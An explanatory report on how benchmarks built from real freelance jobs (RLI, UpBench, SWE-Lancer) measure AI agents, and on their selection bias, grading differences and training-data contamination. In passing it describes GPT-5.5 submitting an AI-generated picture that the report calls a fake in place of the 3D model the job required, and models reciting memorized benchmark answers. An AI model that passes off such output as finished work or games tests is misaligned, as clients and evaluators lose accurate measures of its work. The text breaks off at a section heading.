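# Validity problems when AI agents are tested on real commissioned work

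## What are tests built from paid work, and what would make them valid?

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as a command line or a desktop, to finish a task. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks use tasks written for the test, but since 2025 a few groups have used commissioned work, which means jobs that a client ordered from a person and paid for. Most of these jobs come from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. The agent gets the instructions and files for a job and submits its own version of the work. Its score is the share of jobs it completes or their total dollar value.

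If an agent completes 16 percent of a set of paid jobs, it does not necessarily follow that machines can now do 16 percent of paid work. Whether that conclusion is valid depends on how the jobs were selected, who judged them complete, and much else.

### Why researchers turned to paid jobs

Older benchmarks for language models resemble exams. The model reads a question and gives a short answer, and a program compares the answer with a key. By 2025 the leading models had close to the maximum score on many of these tests, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that it was still unclear what the gains meant for economically useful work. Benchmarks for agents also existed, but they concentrated on software engineering, web browsing and basic computer use, which are a small part of the paid work people do on computers.

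It may also be impossible for an answer key to capture work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that a piece of work is complete only when the next person can inspect and use it. They accept that matching a short answer against a reference is good evidence of a capability such as answering questions about a text. But a correct figure with no source is of little use to a reviewer who has to verify it. The same table of numbers can be the last step of an analysis in one job and a check during an audit in another, with different standards for each.

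Freelance jobs are well suited to testing because they are self-contained. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers and helped build one of these benchmarks, said it used freelance jobs because each comes with a clear brief (the written description of what the client wants), a price and a deliverable (the files handed over as the finished job). Testers can therefore measure whether an agent could replace the freelancer for the whole project, whereas earlier tests mostly measured whether it could help with parts. An employee's work rarely divides into such self-contained projects, which limits how far the results apply to employees.

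### One project, from brief to verdict

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, is an example of such a test. For each of its 240 projects, a professional supplied the brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable they had made, which serves as the reference. The professional usually also reported the hours the work took and its price.

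In one project, a client who had designed a new set of earbuds wanted five short, high-quality 3D animations to market them. The animations had to show the silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, a sleek charging case, and a decal marking left and right. The client supplied three pictures of an earbud, one of the battery mechanism and one of the case, and expected the animations as MP4 files, plus 3D models of the earbuds and the case. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three benchmarks written for the research institute Epoch AI.

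To attempt the job, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and instructions. The RLI team ran some models on a remote Linux desktop with a mouse, keyboard and screenshots, and others from a command line with added tools for generating images, speech and video. Commercial agents such as Manus came with their own scaffolds. The agent's instructions were to create only the deliverables in the brief and to ask no questions.

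No agent in the first round produced acceptable earbuds. The Washington Post (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet made poor 3D models, while Manus made none and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that a person would do this job in 3D software with a visual interface, whereas a chatbot usually tries to make the object by writing code.

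An interior design project in the same benchmark, which took the professional 22 hours, is harder to judge than the earbuds. The client sent a metric floor plan, site photographs and some extra measurements, and wanted three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts for the apartment with dimensions in feet and inches, and plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and the toilet installation. When newer models tried it in 2026, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the picture as a fake because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been based on was untextured and malformed. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better than the other models, but its work also fell short of what a client would accept.

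### The automation rate

RLI's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which judges find the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. Three human judges compare the two deliverables, and the majority verdict decides. Each judge chooses one of three verdicts: the agent's version is worse and a reasonable client would refuse it; it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it; or it is acceptable and better overall. The last two verdicts count as success.

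At publication, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 with a stronger scaffold had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects.

The automation rate gives no partial credit. An agent that delivers five good clips but no 3D models fails the earbuds job, just like one that delivers an empty folder. To register near misses, Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare agents with each other, and turned those comparisons into a chess-style ranking score. The automation rate also doesn't account for price, so a completed $50 logo counts as much as a completed $5,000 architectural project. A score that weights each completed job by its price can therefore rank the same agents in a different order.

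### Three benchmarks from Upwork, and two that only resemble them

Before RLI, OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from software jobs. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) describes its tasks as ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, along with management tasks in which the model chooses between competing proposals. Upwork's researchers then built UpBench, which they restricted to simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price and a verified payment (Yi, Liu and colleagues, *UpBench*, 2025).

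| Benchmark | Size | Kind of work | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Over 1,400 tasks, $1 million in total | Software engineering and related management choices | Code passes automated tests; choices go through a separate comparison |
| RLI | 240 projects, $143,991 in total | 23 categories, mostly with visual or audio output | Judges find the deliverable at least as good as the professional's |
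| UpBench | 322 jobs | Eight categories, including writing, translation, data and engineering | Experts check the deliverable against a rubric |

The last column matters most for what follows. UpBench's experts wrote a rubric, a list of 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria, for each job from the job post, without seeing what the original freelancer had delivered. RLI's judges compare the agent's work with the professional's files. "Completed a paid job" therefore means something different in each of the three benchmarks, and their percentages are not directly comparable.

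Two better-known benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents, also claim to measure valuable work, but nobody commissioned their tasks. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts devise 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. For APEX-Agents, the company Mercor had bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers devise 480 tasks, then revised them to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham compared both benchmarks with RLI in February 2026. They judged RLI more realistic because its tasks are real projects, and could not tell how much the revisions had made APEX-Agents differ from ordinary professional work. The difficulty of a commissioned job comes from what a client needed, which can include details a task-writer might never think of, such as a metric plan that has to be returned in feet and inches.

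Still, a test built from real work can be unrealistic in other ways. RLI gives the agent only the files it needs, while APEX-Agents mixes them with documents from unrelated projects, which is closer to an office. In all three benchmarks, the agent works from a single fixed prompt and can't consult a client. The origin of the tasks explains at most part of the gap between the top scores in February 2026 (74 percent on GDPval, 30 on APEX-Agents and 4 on RLI). RLI's projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with 7 for GDPval and 2 for APEX-Agents, and most RLI projects require images, video or sound, where models are generally weaker than with text.

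A task can also have a price without having been commissioned. Noever and McKee built a benchmark from job postings on Freelancer.com, another marketplace. They turned each posting into a small, self-contained programming or data task with automatic tests, and used a statistical model to predict its price. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model, "earned" $1.52 million out of about $1.6 million. By their account, the best model on SWE-Lancer had earned roughly $400,000 out of $1 million. Both results are in dollars, but no client paid for the tasks that Haiku solved.

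### Validity belongs to a claim

In educational and psychological testing, where the theory of validity developed, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score, rather than a property of the test itself. Hua and colleagues take this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick. It implies that the same benchmark score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

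Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the idea in a line of logic:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. I follows from M(F) only when combined with A, and a more ambitious inference needs more assumptions. For example, Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects. To infer that it would complete about 16 percent of further projects collected in the same way, one must assume that the model is independent of the test projects (it did not train on them, for instance), that the projects are independent draws from a single pool, and that 240 is enough for a steady estimate. To infer that it would complete 16 percent of the jobs on Upwork, one must also assume that RLI's pool resembles Upwork's, which the score cannot establish.

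People who cite these benchmarks usually want to go further still. Their reasoning tends to run through five claims:

1. The agent did this job.
2. A client would have paid for the result.
3. The agent can do jobs of this kind in general.
4. The agent can automate work.
5. The agent is near a dangerous capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

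Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare the steps in such arguments to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the inference even if the others hold. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that steps may not connect even when each has good evidence, because what one study measured is not what the next starts from. To connect, two steps must match in what is tested, the cases covered, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or separate evidence must link them. In Reynolds's example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented statements) because of how the tools looked up sources, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

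The five claims about paid work involve inferences of this kind. Doing a job and getting paid for it are separate events. A benchmark records that a test passed, a rubric was satisfied or a panel approved, but the original client never saw the agent's work. A client who looked only at the picture of GPT-5.5's bathroom might have been pleased with it until a builder needed the 3D model.

Generalizing from these jobs to jobs in general is a sampling problem, and experience with other benchmarks suggests that rankings generalize better than percentages. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original recipe, models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures but stayed in the same order. A benchmark of paid jobs could likewise rank agents correctly while giving a wrong estimate of how much work they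 can do. That error would matter a great deal because the percentage is what news coverage reports.

A test score describes a model in a particular scaffold, working alone from a finished brief, but a claim about automating work is about what happens inside firms. There, somebody first has to find out what the client wants, and several people may handle the agent's output before anyone relies on it. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents scored very high on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the jobs would still exist, and people would delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking.

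The claim about danger does not follow from the claim about automation. An agent could take over a large share of illustration and bookkeeping without coming near any danger threshold, and another could be dangerous in one narrow field while failing most freelance jobs. Testing an agent on earbud animations gives little direct evidence of whether it can break into a computer network. Anyone who treats a score on paid work as a warning sign needs separate evidence that the two kinds of ability rise together from one model to the next.

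## Which jobs get into the test, and which are left out?

A score on paid work is an average over the jobs in the test, so the same agent would score differently on a different set of jobs. Selection bias arises when the jobs in the test differ systematically from the jobs people take the score to describe. RLI and UpBench both draw on Upwork, but with nearly opposite aims. The RLI team left out most writing jobs because AI could already do much of that work, while the Upwork researchers who built UpBench looked for jobs an agent had a fair chance of finishing.

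### From 64 categories to 240 projects

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, such as bookkeeping, web development and 3D modeling. Mazeika and colleagues started from that list and removed the categories whose jobs they could not turn into standardized tests. The main text of their paper gives 43 eligible categories and the appendix gives 45, but removing the 18 categories they name would leave 46. These differences are too small to matter for the score, but they would be a problem for anyone trying to repeat the selection.

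Next, the team posted an Upwork job for each eligible category and bought samples of past work from the freelancers they hired. These 358 freelancers, who averaged 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours on the platform, supplied 550 projects. The team kept the 207 projects (about 38 percent) that had complete briefs, usable files, formats its viewing software could display, and deliverables a reasonable client would accept.

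The team found another 33 pieces of digital work online and asked their makers for permission, a price and the number of hours the work had taken. Seven more projects were in lines of work missing from Upwork's list, and the team commissioned some of these itself. The three figures add up to 247, seven more than the final total. About one project in six came from outside the ordinary Upwork categories. Mazeika and colleagues say only that clients paid for the majority of the projects.

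The finished benchmark covers 23 categories, so about 20 eligible categories were lost during collection and cleaning, although no rule excluded them. Bookkeeping, civil engineering and network administration are not among the remaining categories. Video makes up about 13 percent of the projects, 3D modeling 12 percent and graphic design 11 percent, according to Neurohive, a website that covers AI research. Brand and Burnham attribute this lean toward multimedia to a practical requirement that judges be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer.

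### What each exclusion does to the score

Mazeika and colleagues did not test how each exclusion changed the results, but the likely direction is often clear.

| Work left out of RLI | Example | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Work that requires talking with the client | Tutoring | Higher score |
| Teamwork | Project management | Higher score |
| Work on a client's live services | Testing a client's website | Probably higher score |
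| Work whose results take time to appear | Search engine optimization | Unclear |
| Files that the web viewer cannot display | Desktop applications | Probably lower score |
| Most writing | Blog posts, marketing copy | Lower score |

RLI's agents aren't allowed to ask questions, so they would fail nearly every job that depends on a conversation. Leaving those jobs out makes the agents look better than they would across all remote work. The effect of leaving out search engine optimization (getting a website to rank higher in search results) is harder to judge. Models do fairly well at the writing it involves, but it may take months to find out whether the work succeeded.

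The viewer requirement removed desktop applications and back-end development, which is work on the parts of software that run on a server, out of the user's sight. Models are comparatively good at writing code, so leaving out these jobs probably lowered their scores.

Excluding writing could matter even more, because RLI scores in 2025 were so close to zero that a few easy jobs would have raised them a lot. If writing had made up a tenth of the test, an agent that completed half of the writing jobs and scored 2.5 percent on the other projects would have scored about 7 percent overall. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, completed roughly half of UpBench's simple writing jobs. GPT-5 completed only 14 percent of them, and at that rate its RLI score would have risen from 1.7 to about 2.9 percent.

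Commentators have sometimes noticed only the exclusions that help the agents. A United Nations University article on RLI pointed out that the researchers had dropped customer service, project management and live interaction as even harder to automate, and concluded that the 2.5 percent was for "the easy stuff." But the researchers also dropped the writing categories, because they were too easy.

Mazeika and colleagues left out whole categories of work that most agents can already do, such as writing, because these jobs add little information to a test meant to track progress. They did not go through the remaining projects and remove the ones that models had solved. The exclusion is sensible for comparing agents, but it biases estimates of the share of remote work an agent can do, because clients still pay for writing.

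### UpBench's search for feasible jobs

Yi and colleagues began with completed Upwork jobs and kept those with a fixed price, a single milestone (one stage of work with one payment), clear requirements and a verified payment. They excluded hourly work because its scope is harder to define. Freelancers with experience in the relevant field then read each post and its attachments and judged whether someone could do the job from these alone. They were told to watch for dead links, missing product names and work that needed access to a client's own accounts. They also screened for personal information, and another expert checked the jobs that passed.

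This process produced 322 small jobs. According to Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index*, the company's public account of the benchmark, 90 percent had budgets between $10 and $200. Upwork says that the vast majority of work on its platform is typically open-ended or highly complex, and that it deliberately left such jobs out because they are ill-suited to AI agents. Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that his team had picked simpler tasks to give an agent "some kind of traction."

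*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the pipeline in which an automated "Qualification Agent" judged which jobs were feasible before people checked a subset of them. Because an AI system decides what counts as feasible, such a filter could favor jobs that suit AI systems. For UpBench, Yi and colleagues report that people made that judgment.

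Upwork (2025) put simple jobs like these at less than 6 percent of its gross services volume, the total amount clients spend through the platform. Their share of the number of jobs must be larger, because simple jobs are cheap. If the average simple job cost a tenth as much as the average other job, 6 percent of the spending would correspond to 39 percent of the jobs. UpBench could therefore describe a fairly common kind of job that accounts for little of the spending. Even within that group, Yi and colleagues chose jobs for feasibility and did not try to match the mix of work on the marketplace.

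Upwork chose the jobs to be easy, but its filter also let through some that the agents had little hope of doing. UpBench's agents had no web access, and one of the five sample jobs that Upwork published was to make a spreadsheet of every bank branch listed on a particular website. Another was to collect the names, email addresses and LinkedIn pages of marketing staff at American app companies. This kind of work, called lead generation, dominates UpBench's sales and marketing category. A third job was to write a medical blog post, with the topic and keywords promised "later on."

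### The same models on both tests

Two models took both tests in roughly the same period.

| Model | RLI | UpBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% (4 of 240) | 19.6% (63 of 322) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% (2 of 240) | 19.9% (64 of 322) |

GPT-5's success rate is about 12 times as high on UpBench as on RLI, and Gemini's is about 24 times as high. These ratios are unstable because GPT-5 succeeded on only four RLI projects and Gemini on only two, but chance cannot account for the gap. GPT-5's 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.7 to 4.2 percent on RLI and 16 to 24 percent on UpBench.

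The jobs themselves explain part of the difference between RLI and UpBench. Half of RLI's projects cost $200 or more, while at most a tenth of UpBench's cost more than $200. RLI consists mostly of visual and audio work, and UpBench has no design category. More than a third of UpBench's jobs are in writing or in sales and marketing, and RLI lists no categories in either field.

Grading probably widens the gap. UpBench instructs its evaluators to disregard any quality beyond the rubric's criteria. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics in early trials and abandoned them, because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Plain but complete work therefore has a better chance of passing on UpBench, although a single missed requirement can fail it there too.

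The difference in tools should have narrowed the gap between the RLI and UpBench results. RLI's agents could browse the web, and GPT-5 and Gemini also had software for generating images, speech and video. UpBench's agents could do little more than read the text of attachments and save files, even though many of the attachments were images. With RLI's tools, they would presumably have done better. However, RLI's first agents had only an hour per project and, as Brand and Burnham note, little of the relevant software installed, which must have hurt them on long multimedia projects.

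*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark score as the combined result of the model, its tools, the environment and the checking procedure. RLI and UpBench differ in their jobs and in all of these factors except the model. Isolating the effect of job selection would require running one agent with one set of tools on both sets of jobs and grading every deliverable by both methods. Without that experiment, the scores show only that job selection, grading and test conditions together can change a result more than tenfold.

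### Reweighting by category

The effect of one kind of selection, the mix of categories, can be estimated from UpBench's own results. An overall score S is a weighted average of the scores in each category:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the agent's completion rate in a category, and w is that category's share of the jobs. Changing w while holding r fixed gives the score the same agent would get on a different mix of jobs.

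| UpBench category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 43 | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Writing | 51 | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Accounting and consulting | 91 | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| Admin support | 33 | 21% | 6% | 6% |
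| Translation | 12 | 17% | 25% | 8% |

With these job counts, the rates reproduce the published overall scores of all three models exactly. Claude, for example, completes 128 of the 322 jobs, or 39.8 percent. The counts are partly inferred from the percentages. Yi and colleagues describe engineering and architecture as one of the two largest categories, but if it had 91 jobs and accounting had fewer, Claude's total would be several points too high.

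If software made up half of the jobs and the other categories kept their relative sizes, Claude's score would rise from 40 to 53 percent. If admin support made up half instead, the score would fall to 32 percent. Claude is the same in both cases, so a headline figure for how much freelance work it can do depends heavily on which jobs the test-maker happened to collect.

The category mix can explain only part of the gap between UpBench and RLI scores, because a weighted average cannot fall below the lowest rate that goes into it. GPT-5's lowest category rate on UpBench is 6 percent, in admin support, so no reweighting of UpBench's categories could bring its average down to the 1.7 percent it scored on RLI. Gemini's lowest is 4 percent, in writing, and it scored 0.8 percent on RLI. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as the design work that UpBench lacks, larger jobs within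 each category, or the way the two tests were run and graded.

These calculations assume that Claude would do as well on other software jobs as on the 19 in the test. Those 19 were small, fixed-price and clearly described, so its success rate on Upwork's larger software projects is probably lower. The samples are also very small. The 95 percent interval for Claude's software rate runs from 46 to 85 percent, and its translation rate is based on two successes in 12 attempts. Reweighting UpBench to match the marketplace would require many more jobs in each category, and figures from Upwork on how many jobs of each kind clients buy.

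### Finished jobs and $41 samples

Some jobs posted on a marketplace are never taken, are cancelled halfway, or end with the client rejecting the result. UpBench contains none of these, because it includes only jobs that ended in a completed contract and a payment. RLI also drew mainly on finished work, and its team checked that a reasonable client would have accepted it. Studying only completed jobs produces survivorship bias.

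Here the bias favors the agents. The benchmark leaves out jobs that fail because the brief contradicts itself, the client keeps changing the requirements, or the request is impossible at any price. An agent that took whatever clients posted would run into these jobs.

Survivorship bias also inflates the human success rate. Every RLI project comes with a successful human deliverable, so the professionals' success rate is 100 percent by construction. Freelancers who would have failed at the earbuds animation are not in the data. Fable 5, which completes 15.8 percent of the projects, is therefore compared with the person who succeeded at each one, and another freelancer hired from the same category might well have failed some of them. Measuring the ordinary human rate would require giving the same briefs to new freelancers and having judges grade their work without knowing who made it.

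RLI's main source also leaves out work that freelancers were unwilling to sell. Sellers received $15 to $200 per sample, $41 on average, while the projects in the benchmark had cost $633 on average. Sellers also had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work, which probably excluded confidential projects and anything the client fully owned.

Letting freelancers choose which projects to submit could make the test harder or easier. They might offer the work they are proudest of, which would set an unusually high standard for the agents. They might also choose whatever was tidy and easy to find, since $41 is little compensation for reconstructing a complicated project from old emails and half-finished files. Brand and Burnham found the public samples from RLI generally reasonable, but could not tell what nuance had been lost through the suppliers' weak incentive to make the tasks realistic.

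The briefs raise a similar concern, because they may make the agent's job easier than the freelancer's was. Each brief came from a freelancer who had already finished the job and knew what the client turned out to want. The RLI team kept the client's original wording where it could, but it also made sure every brief was complete and put them all into a standard format. If the client settled a question in the third week of the original project, the agent may have the answer in its instructions from the start.

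### Does RLI resemble Upwork?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that RLI is a highly representative sample of remote knowledge work. Their main evidence is that its projects take about 29 hours to complete on average, which matches the average for jobs on Upwork. This answers one common complaint about benchmarks, that they consist of short exercises. An agent that can only sustain an hour of useful work should have trouble with many RLI projects, as it would with many real ones.

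The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The Upwork figure comes from 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers. Jobs by the same person tend to be similar, so these provide less information than 275 jobs by different people would. For RLI, the freelancers reported their own hours, and 16 percent of the projects have no completion time. The times also vary widely around the average. Half of the projects with a reported time took 11.5 hours or less, and the longest took 450.

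Project length also appears to be a poor guide to difficulty for agents, a more basic problem that became visible only once agents had completed enough projects to analyze. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety compared success rates across projects of different lengths and found that agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a professional but beyond the models, while digital art that would take a person hours can take a model minutes. Two sets of jobs can therefore have the same average length but differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so matching Upwork's hours does not show that RLI is as difficult for agents as Upwork's jobs are.

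The team also had a language model sort each RLI brief into software, research and writing, or other work, and found far more variety than in earlier benchmarks. But for Upwork, the model sorted the names of the 64 categories instead of actual jobs, so web development and physical sciences each counted once, however many jobs clients had posted in them. The comparison shows that RLI reflects the variety in Upwork's list of categories, but not whether it reflects the mix of work that clients buy.

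Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, and add that software makes up a larger share of actual Upwork jobs than of RLI's. Software is one of the things models do best, so a test with Upwork's actual mix of jobs would probably have produced higher scores. How much higher is unknown, because the software jobs RLI left out might also have been harder than the ones it includes. Most of the projects with known dates are also up to five years old, and the freelance market has changed since then.

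A more convincing approach would be to draw jobs at random from everything clients bought in a given month, and then record which ones could not become test projects and why. The exclusions would remain, but readers could see how much of the market they removed. "Agents completed 16 percent of the testable jobs, which were a third of all jobs" would be a less striking result than a single percentage, and a far more useful one. (The "third" is invented, since nobody has published the real figure for RLI.)

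### One company's code

SWE-Lancer has many more tasks than RLI or UpBench, but they all come from one company, Expensify, which makes expense-management software. Expensify says that all 1,488 tasks came from its own freelance jobs and its open-source code. The company was promoting its part in the benchmark when it wrote this, but it is in a position to know which jobs it paid for.

Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a re-implementation of the benchmark in a public library of AI tests, separately supports the claim. It describes its 463 tasks as Upwork postings for the Expensify repository, and each task runs in a working directory inside that code. Its developers had to get the tasks running, so they would have noticed if some belonged to another company's software. For the remaining thousand or so tasks, the evidence is Expensify's own account.

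Having a single client makes the tasks easier to compare, since they share a codebase and a hiring process. But it also makes them much less independent than their number suggests. How well a model knows Expensify's programming framework can help or hurt it on hundreds of tasks at once. Adding more Expensify tasks would make the estimate for Expensify more precise, but it wouldn't help predict how the model would do on a bank's old database or a hospital's scheduling system.

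The overall score on SWE-Lancer also depends on its mix of tasks. In the version that Inspect Evals describes, the model writes code in 198 tasks and chooses between competing proposals in 265. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 8 percent of the coding tasks and 37 percent of the choices. Its average over all the tasks is about 25 percent, three times its rate on the coding tasks, which are what most people would think of as freelance programming.

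SWE-Lancer's focus on software is typical of the field. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with employment and pay across 1,016 American occupations. Programming dominates the benchmarks, but most human work and economic value are in other occupations. RLI instead consists mostly of visual and audio projects, with little software. Averaging the SWE-Lancer and RLI scores would not give a representative result, because neither test includes the bookkeeping and customer service that many people do for a living.

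## Could the agent have seen the answer, or passed without doing the job?

Even a well-chosen set of jobs gives a misleading score if an agent can pass without the skill that the work requires. This can happen in four ways:

- The finished job was in the model's training data.
- The agent finds the finished job online during the test.
- The agent has the benefit of hindsight, because it knows things that the original worker could not have known.
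- The grading system accepts a submission that does not do the job.

Contamination means that a model was exposed to test tasks or their answers, in training or during the test. Faulty grading is a separate problem, but it can make contamination worse.

Paid work is prone to contamination because clients often buy things to publish them. The earbuds company wanted its animations for marketing. Clients put blog posts and logos on their websites, and freelancers may also include them in online portfolios. By the time anyone turns such a job into a test, the answer may have been public for years.

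Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, leaves an even fuller record. SWE-Lancer's tasks come from Expensify's public code, where the fixes end up alongside the discussions that led to them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, naterush, looked at three of these tasks and found that the public comments described how to build the solution. Those comments could have been in a model's training data, even though the benchmark does not show them to agents.

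### Answers in the training data

The best evidence of how extensive such exposure can be comes from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark published in 2023. Nobody commissioned its tasks for pay, but they too come from public code. Each is a resolved problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

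Two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that leading models had memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, correct fix and tests for each task, and had it question three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Another model judged how much task-specific information they revealed. For the worst cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself.

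All three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced either the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. Gemini recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The comment is stronger evidence of earlier exposure to the task than a matching fix, because a good programmer might arrive at the same four-line change independently but is unlikely to word a comment identically.

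OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. Reciting a fix shows that the model has seen it, but a model may still have seen a fix it fails to recite, and find the task easier as a result.

An agent can pass a test by remembering details of the real project that the task description leaves out. For example, the tests for one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, required a new setting called "edit_only," which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer who had only the description would have had little reason to pick that name.

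GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, 6.2 percent of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The top score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Leaked answers to 6.2 percent of the tasks would be enough to cause that rise, but the similarity of the two figures does not prove that memory caused it.

### Faulty tasks in tests made from public code

OpenAI's engineers also checked whether the tasks were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description left out, such as the name of a function, and so rejected fixes that worked. Other tests checked features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its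 tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

An earlier review by Epoch AI judged the error rate in SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low. OpenAI's assessment conflicts with this less than it seems to, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tasks are concentrated. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16 percent of the full 500. They hardly mattered when models scored 30 percent, but once scores neared 80 percent, many of the tasks still unsolved were ones that no model could reasonably be expected to pass without inside knowledge.

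OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had questioned models and found fewer and milder signs of memorization on this benchmark, and no model had recited a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

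| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 (16% of the set) | 249 (34% of the set) |
| Signs of memorization | Complete fixes and exact task text | Rarer, with no complete fix |

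AI agents investigated the same 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in parallel by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process was more lenient than the engineers' review and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of all 731. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro inflate scores. The engineers judged that about 9 percent of its tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The other broken tasks, about 25 percent of the benchmark, mostly have tests that reject correct work. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent, but the best model had already reached 80.3 percent. Models were therefore passing some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. They may have guessed well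 or memorized the solutions, or the engineers may have been too strict.

OpenAI has a stake in these results because it competes on both benchmarks and recommends the approach of its own GDPval, whose tasks experts write privately. However, it also reported memorization in its own model and retracted its own advice, both of which reflect badly on it.

### What carries over to paid software jobs

OpenAI's two audits did not cover SWE-Lancer, but its tasks also come from public code, so memorization is a risk there too. The risk may be greatest for the management tasks, in which a model has to pick the proposal that the company chose. If the public discussion shows which one, the model needs to remember only that choice, rather than a whole fix, as in a coding task.

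The mismatch between descriptions and tests probably carries over too. OpenAI attributes it to how people write open-source code, where a problem report is part of a long conversation between collaborators and isn't meant to be a complete set of instructions. The design comments that naterush found under the Expensify tasks are an example, although three tasks are a very small sample. Withholding those comments makes the test unfairly hard for a model that has never seen them and gives an advantage to a model that has.

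SWE-Lancer's tests should be less likely to reject working code over a function's name, because they run through the application as a user would, end to end, and any fix that produces the right behavior should pass. They can still miss errors in parts of the application they do not exercise. Inspect Evals has dropped three of the 198 coding tasks because of problems, but that was not a full audit, and the percentages from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro cannot be applied precisely to SWE-Lancer.

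They are even less informative about RLI and UpBench, which have no automated tests. Memory is also less useful for most RLI projects. A model can reproduce a four-line fix from memory, but it would have great difficulty doing the same with a video or a detailed 3D model. The RLI team made ten projects public in 2025, including the earbuds and apartment projects, and Fable 5 still fell short on the apartment in 2026. Memorization is a greater risk for UpBench's blog posts and translations because short pieces of writing are easier to memorize, although its rubrics do not require a match with the original.

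### Looking up the answer during the test

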